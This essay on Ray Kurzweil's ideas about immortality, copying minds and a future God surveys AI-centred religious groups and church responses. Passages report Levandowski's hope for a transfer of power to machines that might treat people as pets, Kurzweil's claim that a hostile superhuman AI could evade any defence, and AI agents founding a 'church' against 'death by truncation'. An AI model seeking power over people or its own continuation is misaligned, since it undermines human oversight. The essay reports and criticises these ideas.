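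Even if a machine designed excellent drugs, researchers would still have to test them in people. Suppose a trial compared 10,000 people aged 65 who took a new drug with 10,000 who did not. If the drug cut deaths by 8 per cent, the reduction needed each year for escape velocity, about 138 people would die in the first year instead of 150. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the trial would have to run for many years, but Kurzweil's timetable requires a further improvement every year. The effect of a drug that halved the death rate would be obvious within a year. His date is therefore more plausible if a few treatments turn out to be spectacularly good than if progress follows the smooth curve he usually prefers.

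### Cryonics and Kurzweil's father

Kurzweil has signed up for cryonics in case he dies too soon. The American company Alcor would keep his body in liquid nitrogen. He told the Guardian that he also meant to create an AI version of himself. By 2024 he had cut his supplements to about 80 pills a day.

He had already tried this with his father. Fredric Kurzweil kept nearly everything, and his son inherited dozens of boxes containing Fredric's 1938 dissertation on Brahms from the University of Vienna, cuttings about his concerts as a teenager, recordings, old bills, and letters to and from the American patron who helped him escape from Hitler. Kurzweil and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, had the writings turned into a program that answers questions by selecting sentences Fredric wrote. Kurzweil found using it a little like talking to his father. Amy Kurzweil tells the story in her graphic memoir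 *Artificial* (2023).

Kurzweil wants to go much further. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is unrelated to Amodei's essay of the same title, reports that he is certain his dead father will be back soon. It objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, or how to build an AI that could turn them into a perfect simulation of a dead person. It also notes that Kurzweil has been right before, for example when he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000.

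Chess is a poor comparison because everybody can see who has won, while nobody could check a reconstructed Fredric Kurzweil against the original. The records also hold far less information than a brain. Fifty boxes, each with 2,500 full pages of typing, would contain about 250 million bytes. Kurzweil estimates that a brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes, and even a single thousand trillion is four million times as much. Photographs, recordings and other people's memories would help, but an enormous number of different minds could have left the same boxes behind. The same difficulty would apply to Tipler's resurrected dead if their makers had to guess.

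The program that picks out real sentences avoids this problem because it generates nothing new. A modern language model could carry on a much livelier conversation in Fredric's style, but his side of it would be invented. A grieving son might value either one, but whether either could be his father depends on what a person is.

### The copy problem

Like Tipler, Kurzweil holds the pattern view of identity, on which people survive as long as their pattern does. He bases this view on the way the body replaces its matter. In *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his essays, he writes that he is a completely different set of stuff from a month ago, since even cells that last for years, such as neurons, keep changing their molecules. According to the 2005 book, half of the microtubules that give a neuron its structure are gone in about ten minutes, and the proteins that power its connections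 last about an hour. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, because the shape can last for years while the water keeps changing.

Kurzweil overstates the facts here. Most neurons in the outer layer of the brain keep the same DNA for life, and a few of their proteins last for years. But his main point doesn't depend on every atom changing. People replace much of the matter in their brains without feeling that they have become somebody else, so keeping the same matter can't be what makes them the same person.

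Kurzweil himself then raises a difficulty, imagining that a machine scans him while he sleeps and builds an exact copy. The copy has all his memories and believes that it is Ray Kurzweil. If someone tells him in the morning that he now exists in a more durable form and that they won't be needing his old body, he writes, "I may beg to differ". The copy has experiences of its own from the moment of the scan, and the original might never learn that it exists. Kurzweil concludes that the copy is someone else, so destroying the original would kill him even if nobody else noticed.

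Kurzweil replies that people could change gradually. Surgeons already give patients implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease, and the patients are still themselves. If doctors replaced one small part of his brain with an electronic equivalent, then another, he would still be there after each operation, and there would never be an old Ray and a new Ray side by side. He expects most people to become mainly non-biological in this way, although he also thinks scanning and copying a whole brain will be possible by the late 2030s.

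But Kurzweil sees a problem with this too. The gradual process ends with an electronic Ray and no biological one, just as if someone had copied him and destroyed the original. He reasons that if copying and destroying is death, gradual replacement must be death as well. The body already replaces itself gradually, so by this reasoning he is always dying and being replaced by somebody very similar. He does not resolve these dilemmas, but says he still believes in the pattern view.

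The argument wrongly treats two processes as equivalent because they end in the same state. A bakery that replaces its ovens, staff and owner over thirty years can still be the same business. If it closed and a stranger opened an identical one next door, the old business would be gone. Similarly, a mind that keeps working while its parts change has a history that a fresh copy lacks, so gradual replacement could preserve a person even if copying does not.

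This supports Kurzweil's preferred route but contradicts his theory. If the history matters, a person is more than a pattern, and having the right pattern isn't enough to survive. A simulation of his father would then be a new person with some of Fredric's characteristics. Cryonics, his fallback plan, might also produce someone else instead of saving him. Kurzweil admits that many methods of revival would rebuild the frozen person from new materials, and that the result would effectively be "Ray 2".

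Gradual replacement also has problems. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined someone saving a ship's old planks as carpenters replaced them, then putting them back together. If doctors did the same with Kurzweil's neurons, two people would have a good claim to be him. It is also unclear how gradual the process must be. Replacing 100 billion neurons over ten years would mean replacing about 300 every second, and his argument includes no reason why that should be safe if replacing them all in one second is fatal.

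The hardest question is whether the electronic parts would keep the patient conscious. The body replaces proteins with more proteins, so ordinary turnover doesn't show that electronics would do as well. Kurzweil says that no objective test can settle whether anything is conscious. Even if the patient said "I'm still here" after the last operation, a copy would say the same. In the 2010 paper in which he rebuilt Good's argument, David Chalmers thinks that consciousness would probably survive such a process and that gradual uploading is the safest kind. But he is relying on a philosophical argument, and a patient who trusted it would be risking his life.

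The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that being the same person is not what matters, as long as someone in the future has the right connections to one's present memories, character and plans. On this view, Kurzweil could regard a copy as equivalent to survival, but he would also have little reason to object to the disposal of his old body after the copy was made, and he plainly does object.

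Kurzweil's plan would also expand people's minds, as well as replace their parts. By the 2040s, he expects the artificial part of people's minds to be billions of times more capable than the biological part. Careful, gradual replacement might preserve a person's original pattern, but that pattern would soon be less than a billionth of the expanded mind. Kurzweil prints Vinge's warning about endless life at the head of a passage on this change, but never really answers it.

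### A new religion

The seventh chapter of Kurzweil's book, "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", contains his most religious statements, though he begins it by arguing against a religious reading of them. The technology writer George Gilder had described his views as a substitute for lost religious faith. Kurzweil admits there are similarities but insists that he wasn't looking for a replacement religion. He had wanted to time his inventions well, and studying trends led him to questions about death and the purpose of life. USC gives his father's death as the original reason for his interest in future technology. Both accounts may be true, since he could have started with a business problem and continued for a personal reason.

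A few pages later he includes a dialogue with Bill Gates, which may not be a transcript, since it takes the same form as his invented conversations with Freud and Darwin. Gates agrees with him "99 percent" but says that "your optimism is almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion", because the old ones served mainly to make death seem acceptable when nobody could do anything about it. The new one would keep traditional religion's respect for conscious beings and the respect for knowledge found in the arts and sciences. Gates suggests that it needs a charismatic leader. Kurzweil says that is part of the old model, and they settle on a charismatic operating system, which Gates says they already have.

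Then Gates asks whether this religion has a God. "Not yet, but there will be," Kurzweil replies. He says that once intelligence fills the matter and energy of the universe, the universe will "wake up" and be conscious, which is about as close to God as he can imagine.

Kurzweil is joking about the operating system but serious about the God, since he makes the same claim in ordinary prose elsewhere. He is less consistent about the religion. In the same chapter he says the world needs neither another dogma nor another cult, and calls his reflections a personal philosophy. The religion he describes to Gates has a moral code, a purpose for human life and a future God, but no worship or revelation.

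Kurzweil's account of the old religions is too simple. He accuses them of "deathist rationalization", or presenting the tragedy of death as a good thing. People do say such things at funerals, but Saint Paul calls death the last enemy to be destroyed. Christians who take Paul at his word agree with Kurzweil that death is bad, but disagree with him about who will defeat it.

Kurzweil bases his idea of God on his theory of evolution. He says that evolution moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, all of which believers ascribe to God without limit. He concludes that evolution moves towards God but never gets there, since exponential growth never reaches infinity. He made the same argument in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, where he called the growth of technology a fundamentally spiritual process.

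Kurzweil is right that exponential growth stays finite, but that means it never gets closer to infinity, because a trillion is still infinitely far from it, just as ten is. Only some of the qualities he lists can be measured. Computer engineers can count calculations per second, but there is no unit for love. Evolution doesn't always increase complexity either, since many parasites have become simpler. Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, who also thought history was moving towards a goal, and replies that humanity's future looks frighteningly open.

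The inclusion of love is the weakest part, because Kurzweil himself doubts that intelligence guarantees it. A universe full of intelligence might therefore be very knowledgeable without loving anybody. In his chapter on dangers, he writes that nothing can fully protect against a hostile superhuman AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the defences of a lesser one. He can suggest only that people practise tolerance and respect for knowledge now, in the hope that their machines will inherit these values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds.

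### The sixth epoch

Kurzweil divides the history of information into six epochs. The first five run from atoms to the merger of people with machines, and he uses them as evidence of acceleration. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter it meets into the best possible computers.

Kurzweil works out when this would begin. He estimates that by 2100, $1,000 will buy 10^60 calculations per second, so $1 trillion would buy 10^69. He thinks computers made from 0.05 per cent of the matter in the solar system could provide that much. The whole solar system might support between 10^70 and 10^80, a limit he expects civilisation to reach early in the twenty-second century. After that, growth would have to come mainly from outside the solar system. At the slower rate he reports in his 2024 book, a doubling every sixteen months, getting from 10^17 calculations per second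 in the early 2030s to 10^60 would take about 190 years, so the first stage would finish in the 2220s.

Kurzweil imagines sending swarms of microscopic robots on the journey instead of people, at close to the speed of light. When a few landed somewhere suitable, they would copy themselves from local materials and build computers, which could receive the rest of their software by radio or laser.

Kurzweil thinks intelligence could fill the universe before the end of the twenty-second century if faster-than-light travel is possible, but says it would take billions of years if it isn't. He would bet on finding a way round the limit within a couple of hundred years, though he admits that this is speculation. He suggests using wormholes, which are hypothetical short cuts through space. He also cites a disputed finding that the speed of light may have changed by 4.5 parts in 100 million over two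 billion years, and hopes engineers could learn to amplify such a change. Without amplification, it would save about 40 hours on a journey of 100,000 years.

If the speed of light is the limit, a civilisation that left the solar system in 2100 would have travelled at most 100 light years by 2200, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. It could also never fill the universe, because the accelerating expansion that troubled Tipler has already put more than nine-tenths of the visible galaxies out of reach. Kurzweil accepts that intelligence would then be confined to a limited region, but this fits badly with his claim in the first chapter that intelligence will saturate the entire universe.

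The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is also a problem for Kurzweil. If a civilisation starts to fill the universe within a few centuries of inventing computers, one that began a million years ago should be easy to see. He concludes that there probably isn't one, and that humanity is in the lead. He admits that this seems very unlikely, but argues that if others had got here first, we wouldn't be here to ask. His argument is reasonable if civilisations do expand in this way, but the lack of evidence fits equally well with their dying out, losing interest, or finding that the engineering doesn't work.

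Even a universe packed with computers might not wake up as a single mind. A signal takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a single thought in a galaxy-sized mind would take longer than people have been farming. Such a mind would be more like many separate minds exchanging very old messages. Faster-than-light communication would solve this problem, which gives Kurzweil another reason to hope for it.

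Kurzweil nevertheless denies that the sixth epoch is an article of faith. In another of the book's dialogues, an invented reader called Molly asks whether he believes in God. He says his only leap of faith is to believe that the universe exists. He calls his expectation that it will wake up "an informed understanding" rather than a belief, because he derives it from the science that describes the universe. Molly observes that this reverses the idea of a creator who started everything and then bowed out, since Kurzweil's conscious universe will "bow in".

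Kurzweil's claim to understanding is too strong, for reasons he gives himself. He calls faster-than-light travel speculative, and he says that science can't establish whether even another person is conscious, so it can't establish that a future universe will be. He also assumes that our descendants will want to turn the stars into computers. In the first chapter he calls a universe full of intelligence the "ultimate destiny" of the singularity, but on the same page he warns that technology will also make people more destructive, so that "its full story has not yet been written". The second statement is more careful. This doesn't mean he relies on revelation, since evidence could change most of his forecast. But the forecast combines a guess about engineering with a philosophical belief about consciousness, so better telescopes or faster computers would not be enough to confirm it.

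### Kurzweil's reply to theists

In the ninth chapter Kurzweil answers several critics, including William Dembski, a philosopher, mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design. Dembski objects that human beings long for freedom, immortality and the vision of God, and that these hopes "cannot be redeemed in the coin of matter". He thinks that if people are only matter in motion, they cannot rise above themselves.

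Kurzweil replies that Dembski is thinking of simple machines. A nineteenth-century automaton had a few thousand parts and always did the same thing. A brain has millions of billions of interacting parts, and its hopes and feelings arise from how they are organised. A machine as complicated as a brain, and organised like one, should have hopes and feelings too. He prefers to call himself a "patternist" rather than a materialist, since he thinks the arrangement is more important than the material. Strokes of paint, for example, become a picture only when they are arranged in the right way. He argues that matter can therefore rise above itself, and has done so at every stage of evolution.

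Dembski's second argument is that a machine could never know God. He defines a machine as something made entirely of physical parts acting on each other. If God changed its state, something beyond those parts would be acting on it, and it would no longer be a machine. Any spirituality it had would have to come from itself. Kurzweil answers that this assumes what it sets out to prove, because Dembski has defined machines in a way that rules out God's influence. He ends by saying that if Dembski's extra-material ingredient really does improve intelligence, he would like some. His objection to the definition is right, because a radio doesn't stop being a radio when somebody outside it turns the dial, and a God who can act on a brain could presumably act on a computer.

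Kurzweil's reply to the first argument is less successful, because he and Dembski mean different things by transcendence. Kurzweil means that a thing becomes more capable than it was, while Dembski means that God, who already exists, freely makes himself known to people and changes them. Even if Kurzweil is right about everything machines will do, he has not offered what Dembski is asking for. Kurzweil's God does not exist yet and will not have created anybody. It also comes too late for people who die before it is finished, unless enough of their pattern survives in a freezer or a few dozen boxes. Even then, by Kurzweil's own argument about copies, the person brought back might be someone else.

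## Religious groups that adopted the singularity, and the churches' answer

Kurzweil told Bill Gates that the world needed a new religion, but he did not found one. Among those who tried, some borrowed creeds and rituals for aims that need nothing supernatural, and others proposed to worship the machine itself. Some Mormons and other Christians came to think that technology might be one of God's methods. All these groups are small, but the established churches have taken the ideas seriously. Since January 2025 the Vatican has published three major documents on AI and human nature.

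### Terasem

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer, launched a satellite radio company and then started a drug company to treat her daughter's lung disease. She and her wife Bina founded Terasem in the early 2000s. According to Terasem, the name combines words for "earth" and "seed", and the inspiration came from Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels. In the novels, a young woman in a collapsing America starts a religion called Earthseed, whose followers hope to settle other planets. Unlike Earthseed, Terasem offers a way to escape death. Its four truths are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential.

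In *Terasem Movement Transreligion*, the founders' son, Gabriel Rothblatt (2013), lists three rituals: uploading, networking and meditation. Networking means meeting and recruiting, and meditation includes prayer and yoga. To upload, members write down a thought, memory or feeling, or talk about it on video, and add it to a "mindfile" on a website, which is much simpler than copying a brain. They can also have it beamed into space. MercatorNet once counted more than 32,000 mindfile accounts, but accounts are free, so the number is a poor measure of membership.

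Rothblatt expects future software to turn a mindfile into a "mindclone", a person's digital twin. Terasem's glossary, quoted in *Reflections on the Truths of Terasem* (2025), calls the result "cyber-resurrection" and requires the revived person to be "legally alive". A writer for the religious magazine First Things, invited to start a mindfile, asked whether Terasem could preserve a person's consciousness and answered, "Uh, no". The mindfile site then had a chatbot that read the user's profile and answered general-knowledge questions, according to First Things' *Marketing Transhumanism* (2008). Terasem said it wanted to test whether a detailed enough mindfile could bring a conscious copy of someone to life.

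Progress in AI has made that test less reliable. A language model can now imitate almost anyone whose writing it has seen, so a lifelike conversation with a mindclone would be poor evidence that the person had come back.

Terasem's scripture also appeals to physics, basing immortality on Dyson's 1979 paper and Tipler's 1989 paper, in a passage quoted in the Turing Church's *Terasem*. The pairing is odd because the two papers depend on opposite kinds of universe, and Dyson did not propose to raise the dead. Tipler spoke at Terasem's first workshop in July 2005 and again at an online meeting in 2022.

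One of Terasem's three organisations has dissolved. Another runs the mindfile site and BINA48, a talking robot head modelled on Bina Rothblatt, and the third hosts the movement's journals. Members meet online on the tenth of each month. Terasem calls itself a "transreligion". Two Kingdoms explains that this means Christians, Jews and Muslims can join without leaving their own faith. According to MercatorNet, most of Terasem's enthusiasts are atheists or agnostics. They can say that God is technological because they mean something people will build together, and they need not pray to it now.

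### The Order of Cosmic Engineers and the Turing Church

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who used to work for the European Space Agency, formally joined Terasem in 2011 and has helped run its online meetings since 2020. He also helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers in 2008. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes the Order's aim of developing ways to preserve consciousness, so that people could upload their minds and reconstruct personalities. Another founding member was William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion who managed research programmes at the US National Science Foundation. Bainbridge thought that religion consoles people for things they can't have and that technology would end it by supplying those things, so in his view the Order's success would make religion unnecessary. The Order seems to have faded, and Prisco does not mention it when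 he describes his work with Terasem.

Prisco's Turing Church, which dates from around 2010, is more a website and a book, *Tales of the Turing Church*, than a congregation. He supports Terasem's interest in cryonics and mindfiles but cares more about space travel and the resurrection of everyone who has ever lived, including people who left no body, brain or recording. He quotes with approval a late friend, Dan Massey, who said people will build a "technodeity" that could reach back through time and force the events leading to its own creation.

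Prisco's hope is more generous than a plan that saves only people with good records, but it makes the mindfile largely pointless, because engineers who could recover a medieval peasant would not need anybody's home videos. Massey's deity also makes effort less necessary, because its builders have no reason to hurry if it will force the events that produce it. Sandberg made the same complaint about an inevitable singularity.

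### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped to start Google's self-driving car project, registered Way of the Future in California in 2015 as a non-profit religious corporation. Its purpose was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it. Valentino (2024), in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, found that for two years the organization reported no activities, income or spending to the tax authorities. It had no building, liturgy or website.

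Levandowski drafted the church's bylaws while Google was suing Uber, his new employer. Google accused him of downloading 14,000 confidential files, and on 16 May 2017 Uber threatened to fire him if he didn't cooperate with the case. He drafted the bylaws the next day, making himself the church's leader until he resigned or died. Harris (2017) found in the tax documents that his title was "Dean".

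Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he served any of it. The church had dissolved a few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). It gave the $175,172 in its account to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

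He told Wired in 2017 that what people are going to create "will effectively be a god", and that he could think of no other name for something a billion times as intelligent as the cleverest person. But it could also be called a very intelligent machine, since people are far more intelligent than beetles without being gods to them. Believers usually worship God because they think he deserves it, and intelligence alone doesn't make something deserve worship. Vinge also used the word "God" for minds beyond human understanding, but he didn't ask anybody to worship them.

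Levandowski also had a more practical motive, which was a peaceful transfer of power from people to machines. He hinted that the machines might treat people as pets or as livestock, depending on how people behaved beforehand. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Valentino that this threat and Levandowski's role as the future god's spokesman were both worrying signs. Being polite to a powerful machine in the hope of good treatment is closer to appeasement than to worship. It also assumes that the machine will care about flattery, which nobody has given a reason to expect.

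In November 2023 Levandowski announced that the church was back and that a "couple thousand people" were taking part, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. A year later, Valentino could find only a Reddit group with 342 members, and could not establish whether Levandowski was involved. One of the group's weekly prayers came from the Infinite Backrooms, a collection of conversations between AI models. A moderator refused an interview because "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" was not a press office.

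### The Church of Molt

*Anden i maskinen* (Fokus, July 2026) lists Way of the Future among new movements that worship AI, with the Church of Molt and Theta Noir, an artists' collective that looks forward to a superintelligence. It quotes Levandowski's promise that people will be able to talk to God "and know that it's listening", and presents it as a move from faith to instant response. The promise was more striking in 2017 than it is now, when huge numbers of people get answers from an AI every day and very few of them pray to it.

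The Church of Molt is the newest of the three, and its supposed members are programs. According to Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026), it started on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026 and that humans could only watch. An agent called RenBot announced Crustafarianism, a religion "for agents who refuse to die by truncation". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and it loses whatever falls outside that limit unless something saves it. RenBot treats this loss as a kind of death. The remedy is "molting", in which an agent discards stale information, keeps what matters and carries on, like a lobster that has outgrown its shell. The church has five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, and claims 1,061 adherents on its website.

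Nobody knows how much of this the agents did by themselves. Elon Musk saw Moltbook as the "very early stages of the singularity", while MIT Technology Review called it "AI theatre". Even if no person told RenBot to found a church, the model behind it had learned from human writing, which includes a lot of scripture and many parodies of it. Fokus's description of a movement that worships AI as a god doesn't fit the church well. Hyde finds no clear moral code in it and no need for a god, and much of its teaching is sensible advice about managing files.

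It does offer the same answer to death as Kurzweil, which is to keep good backups, and this is much more plausible for software than for people. In 1999 Kurzweil also predicted that machines would pray, attend "real and virtual houses of worship" and claim to have spiritual experiences, and that people would probably believe them. Machines on Moltbook have done something like this, but there is little sign that people believe them.

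### Mormon and Christian transhumanists

A group of Latter-day Saints founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in Utah in 2006. It is independent of their church and had several hundred members by the mid-2010s. It mainly holds conferences and talks, which it publishes online, and it welcomes other groups. Its online collection includes Gabriel Rothblatt's introduction to Terasem and a talk, in *Daily Transhumanist Spirituality*, by Jason Xu, who had found Terasem through links on Prisco's site.

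Mormon teaching is much easier to combine with transhumanism than the teaching of most churches. In a funeral sermon of 1844, the founder, Joseph Smith, said that God "was once as we are now", and told his followers that they had to learn to become gods themselves. He also taught that spirit is a finer kind of matter, and that God organised the world from existing materials rather than creating it from nothing. In this teaching, God and human beings differ immensely, but only in degree, and people are supposed to overcome the difference. A Mormon can therefore take the idea that humanity may become posthuman as describing a process already under way.

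Mormons also work on behalf of the dead. They trace their ancestors in enormous collections of family records and are baptized in their place. Tipler had to look for reasons why powerful beings would resurrect their ancestors, but Mormons already consider helping their ancestors a religious duty.

Lincoln Cannon, one of the Association's founders, turned the teaching into what he calls the New God Argument. He borrows from Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. Cannon supposes that humanity survives long enough to become superhuman, and that superhuman civilisations create many worlds like those in their own past. If each natural world led to a thousand created ones, only one world in 1,001 would be natural, and ours would probably be a created one. Cannon adds that beings with superhuman destructive power would wipe themselves out unless they had also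 become more compassionate than we are. He concludes that anybody who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should also trust that compassionate superhuman beings created our world.

The step about compassion is the weakest in Cannon's argument. A civilisation could avoid destroying itself through strict policing, or because a single ruler held all the weapons. It could also be kind to its own members and careless with the creatures it made, and the existence of smallpox is some evidence of such carelessness. Every believer in a good creator has to explain suffering, but Cannon's argument was meant to start from what advanced civilisations are likely to do, so the suffering counts against it.

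Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, also uses Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying. He observes that Kurzweil was a successful inventor for decades but became widely known as a thinker only after he started writing about spiritual machines and a God who does not exist yet. The order of events is roughly right, but computers and the Internet were transforming daily life at the same time, which would have brought readers to a technology forecaster whatever he said about God.

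Christians who don't accept Smith's teaching that God was once a man who progressed to godhood have a harder time reconciling transhumanism with their faith. The Christian Transhumanist Association, which Micah Redding and others founded in the mid-2010s, holds that Christ calls people to help renew the world, including by working against illness, hunger and death. Its members can cite the healing miracles in support, but they have to treat technology as a way of serving God rather than a way of becoming gods.

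### Idols that answer back

*Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, calls it idolatry to look to AI for the meaning people should seek in God. The note adds that AI may be more tempting than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. It argues that because people made AI and trained it on their own writing, those who worship it are really worshipping humanity, and end up enslaved to their own work.

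The note supports this with a passage from the Book of Wisdom, in which the man who makes an idol is better than the idol because he is alive and it never was. Levandowski would not have found this persuasive, because he expected his machine to be far greater than its makers. The Vatican can answer that even a machine that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions, with no inner life. That philosophical claim is disputed, but the case against idolatry doesn't need it, because Christians may not worship anything created, however intelligent. Christian tradition holds that angels are more intelligent than people and have inner lives, and it still forbids worshipping them. In the Book of Revelation, when John falls at an angel's feet, the angel tells him to worship God instead.

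*Antiqua et nova* also objects, in a footnote, that transhumanists treat the body more as an obstacle than as part of the person. This describes Terasem's mindclones and Kurzweil's later stages fairly well. It is less fair to people who mainly want to slow ageing, since they want to keep their bodies for as long as possible.

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV allowed the International Theological Commission to publish, is more thorough. The Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, calls the transhumanist search for immortality "both naive and arrogant". It also warns that a world that trusts machines completely may replace the living God with a "virtual God" (Mares, 2026). The document is less reliable on technology. It says that artificial general intelligence is still far off and will depend on quantum processors, though the most capable systems of 2026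 run on ordinary chips.

But the Commission accepts the desire to go beyond oneself as part of human nature, and points out that Dante had a word for going beyond the human, *trasumanar*, in the opening canto of the *Paradiso*. Christians have spoken of becoming divine since at least the fourth century, when Athanasius wrote that God became man so that people might become god. They meant that God, by grace, lets people share in his life. The Commission contrasts this gift with the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be "like gods", and associates transhumanism with that promise.

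Pope Leo XIV explained his choice of name by comparing AI with the industrial revolution, to which Leo XIII responded in *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the rights of workers. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his own letter, on protecting the human person in the time of AI, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*.

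### Baptists, Methodists and Muslims

Protestants have no single authority, and their pastors disagree. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, who preaches to a Baptist congregation of about 150 in South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". His congregation had been asking him about AI, and he said they were more anxious about it than about anything else in his roughly 50 years of preaching. The Vatican thinks people are deceiving themselves with a tool. Hutchinson thinks AI has an ambition and a part in the end of the world, so he agrees with the Singularitarians at least about its importance.

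In 2023, Jay Cooper, a Methodist pastor in Texas, asked ChatGPT to write a Sunday service. He told Valentino that the result "lacked soul" and that he would not do it again. But he sees no reason to limit how God communicates and thinks God may well speak through technology, a view that leaves room for AI in church without making it an object of worship.

In *Immortality through AI*, Faruque (2026) answers Kurzweil from Islamic philosophy. Kurzweil argues that the brain must be a machine because it obeys the laws of physics, and that a person who becomes software can survive any number of hardware changes. Faruque replies that whether this future is possible or desirable depends on what a self is, and that Kurzweil's view of the self is only one of several.

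In that tradition's most famous argument about the self, the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in empty air, unable to see, hear or feel even his own limbs. The man would still be aware that he existed, so Avicenna concluded that the self is not the body. People who hope to leave the body behind can accept that conclusion, but Avicenna's self is a single immaterial thing that nobody could copy or keep in a file. His argument has a gap, because a man can be aware of himself without knowing what he is made of. Kurzweil's view has a similar gap, since he admits that no test can show whether a copied pattern is conscious.

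### A gift or an achievement

The main theological objection is that resurrection is a gift from God, not something people can achieve. Doctors might one day repair a frozen body, but the patient would still be mortal. In Christian teaching, the risen share in the life of God, which a longer life cannot provide. Jews and Muslims also say that God raises the dead. Observant Jews praise him for it in their daily prayers, and when a man in the Quran asks who could revive rotten bones, the answer is the one who made them the first time.

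Religious transhumanists reply that a gift from God can arrive through human work. Parents produce a child themselves and still thank God for it. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples to heal the sick and, in the same sentence, to raise the dead, and few Christians consider vaccines disrespectful to him. The Mormon Transhumanist Association therefore counts science and technology among the means God has provided for people to become like him, which includes being resurrected.

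This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that defeating death by technology would steal something from God, because that objection would also count against hospitals. It is less effective against the Commission, which welcomes medical progress and objects to something else. For Catholics, God is not one of the beings in the universe, so people do not get closer to him by becoming cleverer or living longer. Cannon believes God is a being whose knowledge, power and compassion people can grow into, so for him the same progress might bring them closer to God. Success in medicine or computing would not settle this disagreement about what God is.

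The two kinds of resurrection would also reach different people. God could raise a slave whose name nobody wrote down, but engineers would have to start with a frozen brain, a mindfile or fifty boxes of papers, and most of the dead left nothing of the kind. Prisco wants to include all the dead, but he has to rely on a future science that can recover the past, and he can't say how it would work.

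## Is belief in the singularity a religion?

Few of the people who expect a singularity belong to Terasem or the Turing Church, and most would not describe their belief as a religion. Critics have described it as one since the 1990s. They usually argue that the belief resembles religion, that it descends from religion, and that it is therefore false.

These claims need different evidence. A critic who sees a resemblance has to explain what counts as religious and check that ordinary secular beliefs don't fit the same description. A claim of descent needs some historical evidence that the ideas passed from religious believers to people who expect the singularity. Whether the singularity will happen depends on computers, brains and economics.

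### The rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals teach that in the Rapture, Christ will take living believers up to heaven and leave everyone else to face a time of disasters. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod made the comparison between the singularity and the Rapture famous in *The Cassini Division* (1998). *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) gives the original wording as "the Rapture for nerds".

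In the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalls MacLeod saying that he got the phrase elsewhere but can't remember where. Stross and Cory Doctorow had just published a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, whose title they "nicked" from MacLeod, according to Doctorow's note *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*.

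In MacLeod's novel the singularity has already happened, so the joke doesn't mean that it is a fantasy. People who uploaded their minds have turned into something alien near Jupiter, and the narrator who mocks them belongs to the force that guards against them. She thinks they were wrong to want what they got, although they had predicted it correctly. Shalizi can't decide whether the narrator is the saviour of the human race or its biggest mass murderer.

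The science journalist John Horgan used the phrase more seriously in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. He called the singularity a religious vision, not a scientific one, and an escapist fantasy that distracted engineers from poverty and climate change. His scientific objection was that nobody knew the neural code, the rules by which the brain turns electrical pulses into thoughts. AI has since advanced without that knowledge, so the objection now applies mainly to uploading. Geraci reports that nearly all the contributors to that issue thought a machine equal to the brain was at least centuries away, a view few experts would hold in 2026.

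Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, has argued the longest that belief in the singularity is a religion. In 2000 he complained that many of his friends and colleagues believed in "an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes" (Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*). Socrates (2011) points out in *Jaron Lanier* that Lanier is neither a technophobe nor a Luddite. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his 2010 book, Lanier allows that higher forms of consciousness might arise over thousands or millions of years, and even hopes they will, but he objects to the belief that this will happen soon. He thinks engineers who expect the singularity may stop designing technology to serve people, just as people who expect the Rapture any day may neglect the problems of this life. His example is Microsoft Word, which would automatically treat a user's text as an outline, leaving the user to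 undo it.

This complaint assumes that the believers are wrong about the date. If superhuman machines were a few years away, preparing for them would be sensible, and Yudkowsky's belief that they were coming led him to work on making them safe. Lanier also says, wrongly, that the Rapture and the singularity can never "be verified by the living". He remembers paintings from his childhood in New Mexico in which cars crash because their drivers have vanished. Anyone who survived that would have excellent evidence of the Rapture. A machine that outperformed people at everything would be just as easy to notice, although nobody could check whether an uploaded person was still conscious.

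The novelist Rudy Rucker called the nerd label "a defensive move", according to Gizmodo's *Kiss my singularity says author Rudy Rucker*. He had a point, since the label lets people dismiss an argument by laughing at whoever makes it.

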